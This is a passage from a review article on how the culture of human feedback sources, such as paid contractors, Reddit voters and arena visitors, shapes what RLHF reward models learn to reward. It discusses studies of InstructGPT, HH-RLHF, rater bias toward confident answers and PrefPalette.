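# How the Culture of a Feedback Source Shapes What AI Models Are Rewarded For

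## How people's choices become a training signal, and where their norms enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers then have people compare answers, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people chose. The method became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) discusses it alongside instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. He describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style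 and of tastes that are hard to quantify. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons, though according to Lambert the frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

People judge style differently in different settings. A one-liner that does well on a forum may seem like a failure to a contractor checking responses against a list of criteria. Each source of comparisons has norms, or shared expectations about jokes, tone, criticism and refusal. "Culture" here means those norms rather than nationality, since two sources that draw on the same country can differ in culture, and one source can span several countries.

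### From a choice to a score

The training signal is built from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label recording which answer a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between recruited participants and a range of models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities the rater cared about.

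Nobody can label every answer a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

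Suppose a question has two accurate answers, one plain and one that opens with a joke. If the reward model scores the joking answer 1.5 and the plain one 0.5, the gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick the joke. For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose the joke and 1.31 if the rater chose the plain answer. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty, and with enough raters splitting 73 to 27, the gap settles near 1. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same choices because the prediction depends only on the gap, so a reward only indicates which answer these raters would probably choose over another.

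In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but, as Liu and colleagues show, keeps the same formula for choices. The raters are no longer involved at this point, but any patterns in their choices now apply to prompts they never read. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they did not claim that it captured "human values" in any broader sense.

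### Where the choices come from

Paid contractors are one of four kinds of feedback source that matter here. They compare answers, following written instructions from the company that wants the labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them.

Preference data can come from internet forums, where members vote on one another's posts, usually with no thought of training a model. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for instance, turns votes on Reddit comments into preference pairs.

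In a model arena, an anonymous visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The best-known arena, now called Arena, had gathered more than 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it.

Researchers also recruit people to talk with models about their values and judge the answers by their own standards. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset collected this way, Community Alignment, with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

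Community Alignment also shows why nationality and culture need separate words. Its raters lived in five countries, but all of them came through a data-labelling platform and did the same kind of task, with guidance to follow their own opinions. An American among them might also vote on Reddit, under quite different expectations about what a good answer looks like. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared datasets from all four kinds of source and found that some datasets reward traits that others penalise. Such a difference doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between people, because other things also shape a dataset.

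### Prompts, answers and labels

Movva and colleagues write the making of a preference dataset as three draws, one after another:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two answers)

Someone writes a prompt, people or models produce two answers to it, and a rater who sees the prompt and both answers picks one. Only the third step is the raters' judgement, but the feedback source can affect all three.

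The culture of a feedback source affects its prompts. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page, so their interests set the topics. Arena visitors ask whatever they like. PRISM encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. If nobody asks anything light-hearted, the ratings will reveal little about humour, whoever gives them.

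The answers people choose between are the easiest part of the process to overlook. On a forum, members write them, presumably with some idea of what other members like. Elsewhere models generate them, and the method strongly affects how the answers differ. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start a conversation about their values. PRISM then sampled its answers independently from 21 models, with settings that favour variety, while Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that the PRISM answers differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. The Community Alignment answers keep a fairly steady style and differ in content, such as whether they focus on environmental issues or social justice, or whether they offer concrete steps or advice about mindset.

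They call a trait on which the paired answers differ a measurable preference, and a trait that predicts which answer the raters chose an expressed preference. A dataset can show an expressed preference only for traits on which its paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the labels can't show whether the raters favour secular or traditional views. When a dataset shows no preference about jokes, the raters may be indifferent to them, or they may never have been offered a choice between an answer with a joke and one without.

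A strong preference in the ratings may not reflect the value it appears to express. In Community Alignment, raters chose answers that stressed sustainability and eco-friendly options 34 percentage points less often, with length held constant. Hostility to environmentalism would be an odd explanation, since 75% of the group place themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues went back to the examples and concluded that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked, and that raters were marking answers down for irrelevance. Because the prompts and the answer generator had made irrelevance and environmentalism coincide, a reward model could easily learn to penalize environmentalism instead.

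### The source as a hidden variable

A reward model normally receives only a prompt and an answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for any information that affects people's labels but is not part of the reward model's input. They write the utility of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and the training data reflect an average over the values of z that happened to occur.

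In a hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The customers' income affected their feedback but was not an input to the reward model. A real example is Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Once a developer merges the two sets of comparisons, the reward model has no information about which objective each label reflects.

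A feedback source fits this definition. In the earlier example, if 73 of 100 forum voters choose the joke but only 27 of 100 contractors do, a score gap of +1 fits the forum and a gap of −1 fits the contractors. A reward model that is not given the source has to produce one gap for both, and that gap depends on how the developer mixes the data.

The standard formula cannot represent the disagreement because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. A common fix gives each rater a reliability number that multiplies the score gap, so that careful raters follow the scores closely and careless ones choose almost at random. This works for noise but helps much less with differences in norms, because a single multiplier rescales every gap by the same factor, while a forum may agree with contractors about facts and disagree with them about jokes.

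The source of feedback can be hidden from a reward model to different degrees. A developer can add the source's name to the input. Even without the name, the wording may reveal the source, since a question full of forum slang probably came from a forum. A reward model that uses such cues could keep the two sets of norms partly separate, but it would then presumably apply forum norms to any user who writes like a forum member.

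### How norms get in

Norms can influence the labels in at least four ways: through who becomes a labeller, what instructions they get, what the screen shows them, and who sees or pays for their judgements. These overlap in practice, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The most familiar way norms enter is through the selection of the people who give feedback. An arena accepts votes from anyone who visits. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test, partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels. They also hired a second group from the same vendors without the test, and that group ranked the models in much the same way. The screening may therefore have mattered less than expected, at least for distinguishing InstructGPT from its much weaker predecessor. Standards can also change without new people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting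 Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models in Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters increasingly rated both answers bad, both among the same voters over time and among newcomers casting their first recorded vote.

Instructions are the route that a developer controls most directly. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes prescriptive labelling, in which the guidelines set out one belief and annotators are asked to apply it whatever their own views. This suits a company that needs to enforce its content policy. Community Alignment instead told raters to use their individual opinion rather than an external rubric. InstructGPT provides the clearest hint that instructions to labelers can affect a model's behaviour. It sometimes hedged on simple questions with one fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and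 colleagues suspected that their own guidelines were the cause. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which may have led labelers to reward hedging and the reward model to pick this up. They did not test this explanation, but each step is plausible.

Raters use their own judgment where instructions are unclear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be consistent, so checking whether raters repeat their own answers will not reveal that they interpret the word differently. If raters from one source tend to interpret it the same way, their agreement will look like reliable measurement.

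The design of the labelling interface also affects people's choices. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites earlier work on labelling hate speech and offensive language in which splitting the task over two screens changed the results significantly. Arena voters have four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learn the models' names only after voting, which keeps a model's reputation from influencing the choice. Some contractor interfaces have instead used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out a tie. People can hold their preferences weakly enough for such details to matter. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had participants compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped their stated preferences, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Context could therefore have a large effect on labels, but the experiment doesn't establish that this effect comes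 from a community's norms. It could also come from button order or inattention.

The effects of audience and money on people's choices are the least understood. Ouyang and colleagues listed who gave the instructions and the fact that labelling was a paid job among the influences on their labels, and the researchers settled edge cases with the labelers in a shared chat room. Forum members vote as part of a community, while arena visitors vote alone and unpaid. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company behind the arena has reached $100 million in annualised revenue from a paid evaluation service, so visitors give away the kind of judgements its customers pay for. Lambert still lists as open questions how a professional setting affects people's preferences and whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.

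## 2017 to 2022: paid contractors working to instructions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. Over the next few years researchers applied it to text, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. For such tasks, the developer usually knows roughly what a good result looks like and needs people mainly to recognise it. Developers approached chatbots the same way. They treated a label as a measurement of what they had asked for, plus some random error, and hoped to reduce the error with clearer guidelines, better raters and more labels.

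Surveys of the field take a similar view, that when a labeller and a researcher disagree, the labeller has probably made a mistake. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) suggests treating raters as "noisily-rational", meaning they usually pick the better answer but sometimes make mistakes. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a mismatch between researchers' intentions and labellers' as a cause of low-quality feedback, which OpenAI addressed by screening labellers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) mentions keeping only the labellers who agree closely with experts.

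The same agreement rate can result from labelling mistakes or from a split in taste. Suppose every pair of answers has one right choice and each labeller finds it independently with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 73% of the time, roughly the rate OpenAI found, p is about 0.84, so about one label in six is a mistake. Now suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of labellers prefer formal answers and 16% prefer chatty ones. Two labellers picked at random to compare a formal answer with a chatty one agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is also 73%. Collecting more labels helps only with mistakes.

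### InstructGPT's labellers

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to a prompt, wrote their own answers to delicate prompts, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement, so agreeing with the client was part of getting the job. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

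Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair.

OpenAI instructed contractors to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In borderline cases, the rule for evaluations was to ask which output you would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". The form had a box for answers that were inappropriate for a customer assistant and another for answers that expressed a moral judgement. Most people have a fairly definite idea of how a customer assistant talks, and they don't expect much sarcasm.

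The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed 73% of the time. If both groups of labellers judged similar material, screening did not make the labels more uniform.

Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. So most of what a reward model learned was common to the labellers rather than peculiar to a few individuals. But all five groups worked for the same client, under the same instructions, and could put questions to the same researchers in the same chat room, so the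 test can't separate preferences that people hold generally from those specific to the project. Each comparison usually went to only one contractor, to save money, so the training data seldom show where two people would have disagreed.

### Anthropic's HH-RLHF workers

Anthropic recruited workers quite differently. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe inviting US-based workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and adding others from Upwork. The team read the conversations of the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote well, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. It did not filter workers by agreement with the researchers. The regular group settled at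 around 30 people.

Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. It paid Upwork contractors by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which encouraged the Mechanical Turk workers to have quicker conversations. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the regular group's comparisons.

Workers wrote their own messages to the model, saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In the other half of the project, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues say that they largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant. The basic task did leave this to the workers, but a longer set of instructions told them that the AI should always be polite and friendly, be "appropriately humble" and not fill time with chatter. The researchers were also in touch with the regular group every day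 on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they discussed difficult cases.

Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 examples, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement looks like noise, because the largest reward model, trained only on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. This would be expected if training on many labels averages out individual slips.

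Other errors were systematic, so averaging does not remove them. The longer instructions warned that the model often invented web links, but Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred answers containing links that did not work. A reward model trained on those choices will learn to favor links. In a similar case, a test on how US presidential elections work, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent, detailed and subtly wrong answer to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers by hand, so the answers may have been unlike anything in the training data.

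### How a job produces a norm

Unlike arena visitors, contractors have a client whose opinion of their work matters to them. Bai and colleagues outline the usual system of quality control. Researchers label a small "golden" set, slip those items into everybody's work and check the results, which gives labellers an incentive to match the researchers and novices an incentive to match experienced colleagues. Anthropic found this system hard to apply to open-ended conversations. Where a company uses it, labellers have a reason to predict what the researcher would choose, which may differ from what they like. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of OpenAI's published account, draws a parallel between managing the labellers and training the model: "human labour also needs reinforcing".

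There is good evidence that the wording and form of the task change people's choices. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of paid raters check answers against a list of errors before giving an overall score, while another group gave only the score. The listed errors were more closely related to the overall scores in the first group, so a checklist affects what people count as quality even when the final question leaves that up to them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores out of seven and direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs of answers. The two methods disagreed on 58% of pairs, including every case where only one method produced a tie.

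The evidence that labellers try to please the client is much weaker. OpenAI surveyed its labellers on whether the task was clear, enjoyable, repetitive and fairly paid, but did not ask whether they chose the answer they liked or the one they thought OpenAI wanted. The labels alone probably can't settle this. The incentives would lead labellers to favour respectable answers, but so would following the instructions, because both companies explicitly asked for considerate behaviour.

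### Confident answers and missed errors

Paid raters also have limited time, and checking a fact takes longer than noticing a tone. Hosking and colleagues tested how tone affects judgements of accuracy. They gave several 2023 models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious, and asked raters recruited through Prolific, a site for research participants, to mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

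| Tone of the answer | Marked by paid raters | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but raters noticed the fewest errors in them. Raters flagged errors at more than half the authors' rate when the answer was cautious and at less than a tenth of it when the answer was assertive, even though the instructions had told them to use Wikipedia or Google. The authors' judgments are not a perfect standard of truth, but their own bias can't easily explain why the gap widens so much with tone. Raters also gave higher overall scores to answers that seemed more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68, though that figure alone doesn't show which caused which.

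Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a related pattern in preference data by counting phrases that express doubt or certainty in a pool of HH-RLHF and three other datasets. Hedges appeared in slightly more of the rejected answers (5.02%) than the chosen ones (4.47%), as did emphatic certainty (2.95% against 2.72%). The labels therefore reflect a mild dislike of doubt, but no preference for emphatic certainty.

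A reward model trained on these datasets scored hedged openings far below plain ones. On questions about capital cities, plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time. In the actual labels, hedged answers won only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough, because Zhou and colleagues scored short fragments such as "I think it's", unlike the answers the model was trained on. Still, it suggests that a small preference among raters can become a large one in the reward model's scores.

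These results are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that InstructGPT hedged too much because its labellers had to reward humility. Anthropic's longer instructions praised humility too. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback, expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions without that training expressed doubt more often. Perhaps the instruction increased hedging on open-ended questions, while the raters' ordinary impatience with hedging had more influence on factual ones. Nobody has tested this, and the published percentages combine all four datasets, so they don't show how much of the pattern comes from HH-RLHF.

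The models described in both studies are now outdated, but the concern remains. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines the users' side of the problem beyond English. It does not show whether today's raters still penalise doubt.

### Did raters teach models to "delve"?

Chatbots use words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more than most writers do. One popular theory is that companies hired raters in countries where these words are more common in formal English, and the raters rewarded what sounded normal to them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists human feedback among several possible causes, along with the choice of algorithm and the settings used to generate text.

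Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the claim about feedback. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts. The version with preference training used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the version without it, though the two also differed in other training. They then wrote 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many words like "nuanced" and one with few, and recruited 400 people from the Global South, about 90% of them from Africa, to choose between them. Nearly half the participants were excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

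That preference is real but tiny, a gap of about 0.1 in reward. If training amplifies small preferences, this result supports the idea that feedback contributes to the habit. It does not support the regional theory in particular, because the study had no raters from other regions for comparison, and American raters might like "nuanced" just as much. Juzek and Ward had also removed every abstract containing "delve", since readers had come to associate the word with AI. The published details about OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters don't support the theory either. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who gave a nationality, one was African, and Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers were based in the United States. The people who rated later models may have been different from both groups.

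### Paid rating since 2025

Paid rating has become larger and more specialised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a six-step scale and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web to check facts but not use AI tools.

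The procedure still treats labels as signal plus noise. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed best and threw out the pair if even those were far apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect, but the figure is high partly because they had removed the disagreements. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, likewise describe as noise the differences in what HH-RLHF annotators value. But their reward models predicted the labels considerably better when the models were also given four simple measurements, including the answer's length and whether it refused, so at least some of the apparent noise had a pattern.

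HelpSteer3 also contains a hint that the company managing the raters can itself be a source of norms. Scale AI's annotators, who judged answers to general, science and coding questions, tended to call one answer clearly better. Annotators from a firm called Translated, who judged answers in other languages, tended towards "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. Since the vendor and the prompts differed between the two groups, the dataset can't show which explanation is right.

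## 2021 to 2025: votes on internet forums

Forum voters have no vendor training and no guidelines. On Reddit, which has thousands of communities called subreddits, any member can vote a comment up or down. Members vote constantly, for their own reasons, and for years developers could download the results for free. This gave them far more data than most companies would pay for. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) formed about 6.8 million preference pairs from 680 subreddits, while NVIDIA's paid annotators supplied a little over 40,000 comparisons for HelpSteer3.

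Votes also seemed likely to be more candid. Li and colleagues argue that people tend to pick the respectable option when they report their preferences to a researcher. In their invented example, a rater chooses *Planet Earth* over *Love Island* as a suggestion for relaxing television, perhaps without wanting to watch it. They don't measure how often this happens. But Reddit doesn't show who cast a vote, so forum voters, unlike contractors, don't have to worry about how their choices look.

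By 2020, Gao and colleagues had trained DialogRPT, a model that ranks possible replies in a conversation, on 133 million examples from Reddit. In 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, described training reward models on votes from Reddit and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, before training them on smaller, more specific datasets. Free data of this kind has since become scarcer. Li and colleagues describe their data, which ends in January 2023, as the last publicly available licensed Reddit dataset.

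### Turning votes into preference pairs

A forum voter approves or disapproves of one comment, perhaps without having read the others, so developers have to construct comparison pairs themselves. The best-known collection is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset by Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), with about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits where people mostly ask questions, including r/AskCulinary, r/AskHistorians, r/askscience, r/explainlikeimfive and r/legaladvice.

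Each pair consists of a post and two comments replying to it, and the label marks the higher-scoring comment as preferred. A comment's score is one, plus its upvotes, minus its downvotes. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so Ethayarajh and colleagues keep a pair only if the higher-scoring comment is also the later one. For example, if someone asks why their bread came out dense, and a reply at 9 a.m. scores 12 while a reply at noon scores 30, the pair is kept. If the scores were reversed, the pair would be excluded, because the earlier reply might have scored higher only because it had three more hours to collect votes.

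The post must also have a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2, so even the losing comment had more upvotes than downvotes. The dataset lists the ratio of the two comments' scores (2.5 in the bread example), so developers can restrict training to clear wins.

Under the timing rule, the first comment on a post can appear in the dataset only as a loser, however good it is, because there is no earlier comment for it to beat. The labels also differ from ordinary comparisons, because many voters may have seen only one of the two replies. Scores of 30 and 12 therefore don't mean that 30 out of 42 people preferred the noon reply. In training, the pair still counts as a single choice between two answers, as if a contractor had read both.

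### What a vote measures besides quality

A comment's text only partly predicts its score. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which of two comments from the same subreddit had the higher score, where guessing would be right half the time. Given only the comments, the models averaged 61.7% across 13 subreddits. Adding the title of each post raised this to 66.1%, and adding the posting time raised it to 73.9%. Adding the author as well didn't help on average. Part of the gain from posting time may reflect busy and quiet periods on the site, because the two comments usually came from different posts. The Stanford dataset avoids this problem by comparing comments under the same post.

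The timing rule doesn't prevent herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes, because a late comment can also happen to get early upvotes that attract more. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Reddit can amplify this effect by moving well-scored comments up the page, where more people read them.

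The volunteer moderators who run each subreddit decide what users can vote on. If they delete every joke within minutes, the remaining votes contain little information about jokes. A single score also hides disagreement, since a comment with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes.

People also vote for what amuses them. In one published example from PrefPalette, taken from r/confession, someone admitted to stealing a toothbrush from a shop at age 11. A reply asking whether the American Dental Association had approved it got more votes than one that said "I think they're looking for you." Both replies are jokes, so the label records only which joke voters preferred, and a reward model trained on it would learn nothing about how to respond to a confession in earnest.

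These influences may help explain why models of Reddit votes go out of date so quickly. Li and colleagues trained models on votes from 2022 and tested them on votes from January 2023. A model that saw only the post and the comment fell from 80.9% accuracy to 56.2%, not far above guessing. Models that also received the posting time did better, at 68% to 69%. Topics change from month to month, which could account for some of the drop, but accuracy should have fallen less if votes reflected a stable standard of quality.

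### Jokes nearly everywhere

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of what Reddit communities reward. They collected 16,000 comments that scored above the 95th percentile for their subreddit, taking 100 from 2016 and 100 from 2022 in each of 80 subreddits. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords that might explain the comment's success. Merging similar keywords left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

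Humour appeared in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Relatability appeared in 77 subreddits in 2016 and 75 in 2022. GPT-4o applied the humour label to about half of the 2016 comments and a third of the 2022 ones. Nostalgia appeared in 53 subreddits in 2016, and accuracy in no more than 20.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Two people checked a sample of 160 comments and found that 77% of the values GPT-4o had named were present. They disagreed with each other most about what was relatable. The instructions also listed the values GPT-4o had already used and encouraged it to reuse them, which could make communities look more alike than they are.

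A bigger limitation is that this part of the study includes only successful comments. The survey shows that humour is common among them, but establishing an expressed preference for humour would require a comparison with comments that did worse. If half of all comments in a subreddit are jokes, for example, about half of its top comments would be jokes even if joking had no effect on votes.

Goyal and colleagues did make such a comparison for friendliness. They sampled up to 2,500 high-scoring and 2,500 low-scoring comments per subreddit for each year and used existing models to rate them for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, which they combined into one measure. Friendlier comments were less likely to score highly in 76% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016, and in 82% in 2022. There were exceptions, such as r/aww (pictures of cute animals), where friendliness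 helped a great deal in 2016. Training on votes from most of these communities would apparently have moved a reward model away from the polite, friendly manner that Anthropic's instructions called for.

### Rewriting a comment to change one trait

Friendly comments may also be blander than unfriendly ones, or more often be thank-you notes that nobody bothers to vote on. To separate the effect of one trait from these other differences, Park and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 8B rewrite real comments. It produced five versions of each comment along one scale, such as very casual to very formal, with instructions to keep the meaning. Filters then removed about a third of the rewrites, mostly to catch garbled text and changes of meaning. A model trained on the subreddit's past votes predicted a score for the original and each remaining rewrite. In their illustration, changing "ty!"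 to "thank you" raises the predicted score from 2 to 5, and they attribute the increase of 3 to formality.

They applied this to 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, using scales for politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. All 13 preferred supportive comments to toxic ones. Both this finding and the seemingly contradictory one from Goyal and colleagues could be true. Making a given comment kinder may improve its chances, even if most winning comments are of another kind, such as quick jokes, which score low on agreement and support. The two studies also covered largely different subreddits.

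The communities differed in their preferences beyond supportiveness. The three politics forums disliked casual comments, and r/libertarian particularly liked long and formal ones. All four finance forums preferred humorous comments to serious ones, and r/wallstreetbets, known for profane jargon and risky trades, strongly disliked serious comments.

Park and colleagues compared r/askscience, which bans jokes and memes, with the more open r/asksciencediscussion and the parody r/shittyaskscience. Surprisingly, r/askscience showed the strongest preference for humorous comments of the three. Park and colleagues suggest that a comment that manages to be funny within the rules is probably very good. But the paper is inconsistent here, since it also reports that the ideal r/askscience comment is serious.

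Moderation is another possible explanation. Park and colleagues left out deleted comments, so their model learned about humour in r/askscience only from jokes that moderators had allowed to stay. If those were mostly witty asides in good answers, the model would overestimate how well an ordinary joke would do. Real voters never saw the rewritten comments, so all the scores for them are predictions. A reward model trained on the same votes could also overestimate how much users of scientists' forums like jokes.

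### Importance without direction

PrefPalette uses rewriting for a different purpose, to build a model that predicts votes and indicates which traits matter in each community. Li and colleagues chose 19 traits. Nine concern style, such as formality, humour, sarcasm and empathy. Ten are values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and hedonism.

For each trait, the large model Llama 3 405B rewrote 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits at five levels of intensity. Li and colleagues call these rewrites counterfactual because they show how the comment would have read with more or less of the trait. Any two of the five versions form a pair in which one has more of the trait, so each comment gives ten pairs that nobody has to label. A small model then learned to score the trait from these pairs, just as a reward model learns from preference pairs.

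The 19 small models picked the right version at least 98.4% of the time, but the large model, Llama, wrote both the training and the test material. The scores therefore measure how well the small models match Llama's version of a trait such as sarcasm, which may differ from what a subreddit's members consider sarcastic. The rewrites also don't always isolate the trait. In the published example for supportiveness, the neutral version is two short sentences and the most supportive one is long and effusive, so the two differ in length as well as warmth.

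The final model takes the post, the comment and the outputs of the 19 small models as input, and weights each trait according to context. It predicted 84.9% of pairs correctly on average across 45 test subreddits, compared with 83.7% for a similar model without the traits. So the traits add little to what a model can already learn from the text and posting time, although style traits helped more in r/humor, where accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%. GPT-4o, when asked directly, was correct on only 57.9% of pairs overall. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o hadn't trained on these communities' votes, but its general judgments of comment quality predicted their upvotes poorly.

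The weights are the part that bears on norms, and they are easy to misread. The weight on trait i is

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₁₉))

where eᵢ is a relevance score that the model computes from the trait and the text. The exponentials make every weight positive, and together the weights add up to one. A large weight therefore means that the trait matters to the prediction, but not whether more of it helps or hurts. Sarcasm has its greatest weight in r/MaliciousCompliance, a forum for stories about following orders so literally that they backfire. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the forum values sarcasm. That's plausible, but a forum that hated sarcasm could produce the same weight.

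Comparing a trait with the votes shows whether higher-scoring comments have more or less of it. Li and colleagues did this mainly for r/AskHistorians, where length and "stimulation", meaning novelty and excitement, had the largest weights. Longer comments there scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12. In r/HighQualityGifs, where length had little weight, the correlation was −0.06. Four annotators also rated pairs of r/AskHistorians comments for stimulation, security and power. The correlations with votes were positive for stimulation and near zero or negative for security and power, which had low weights. These checks support the interpretation for one subreddit, though a correlation of 0.12 corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in scores.

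### Crowds compared with editors and judges

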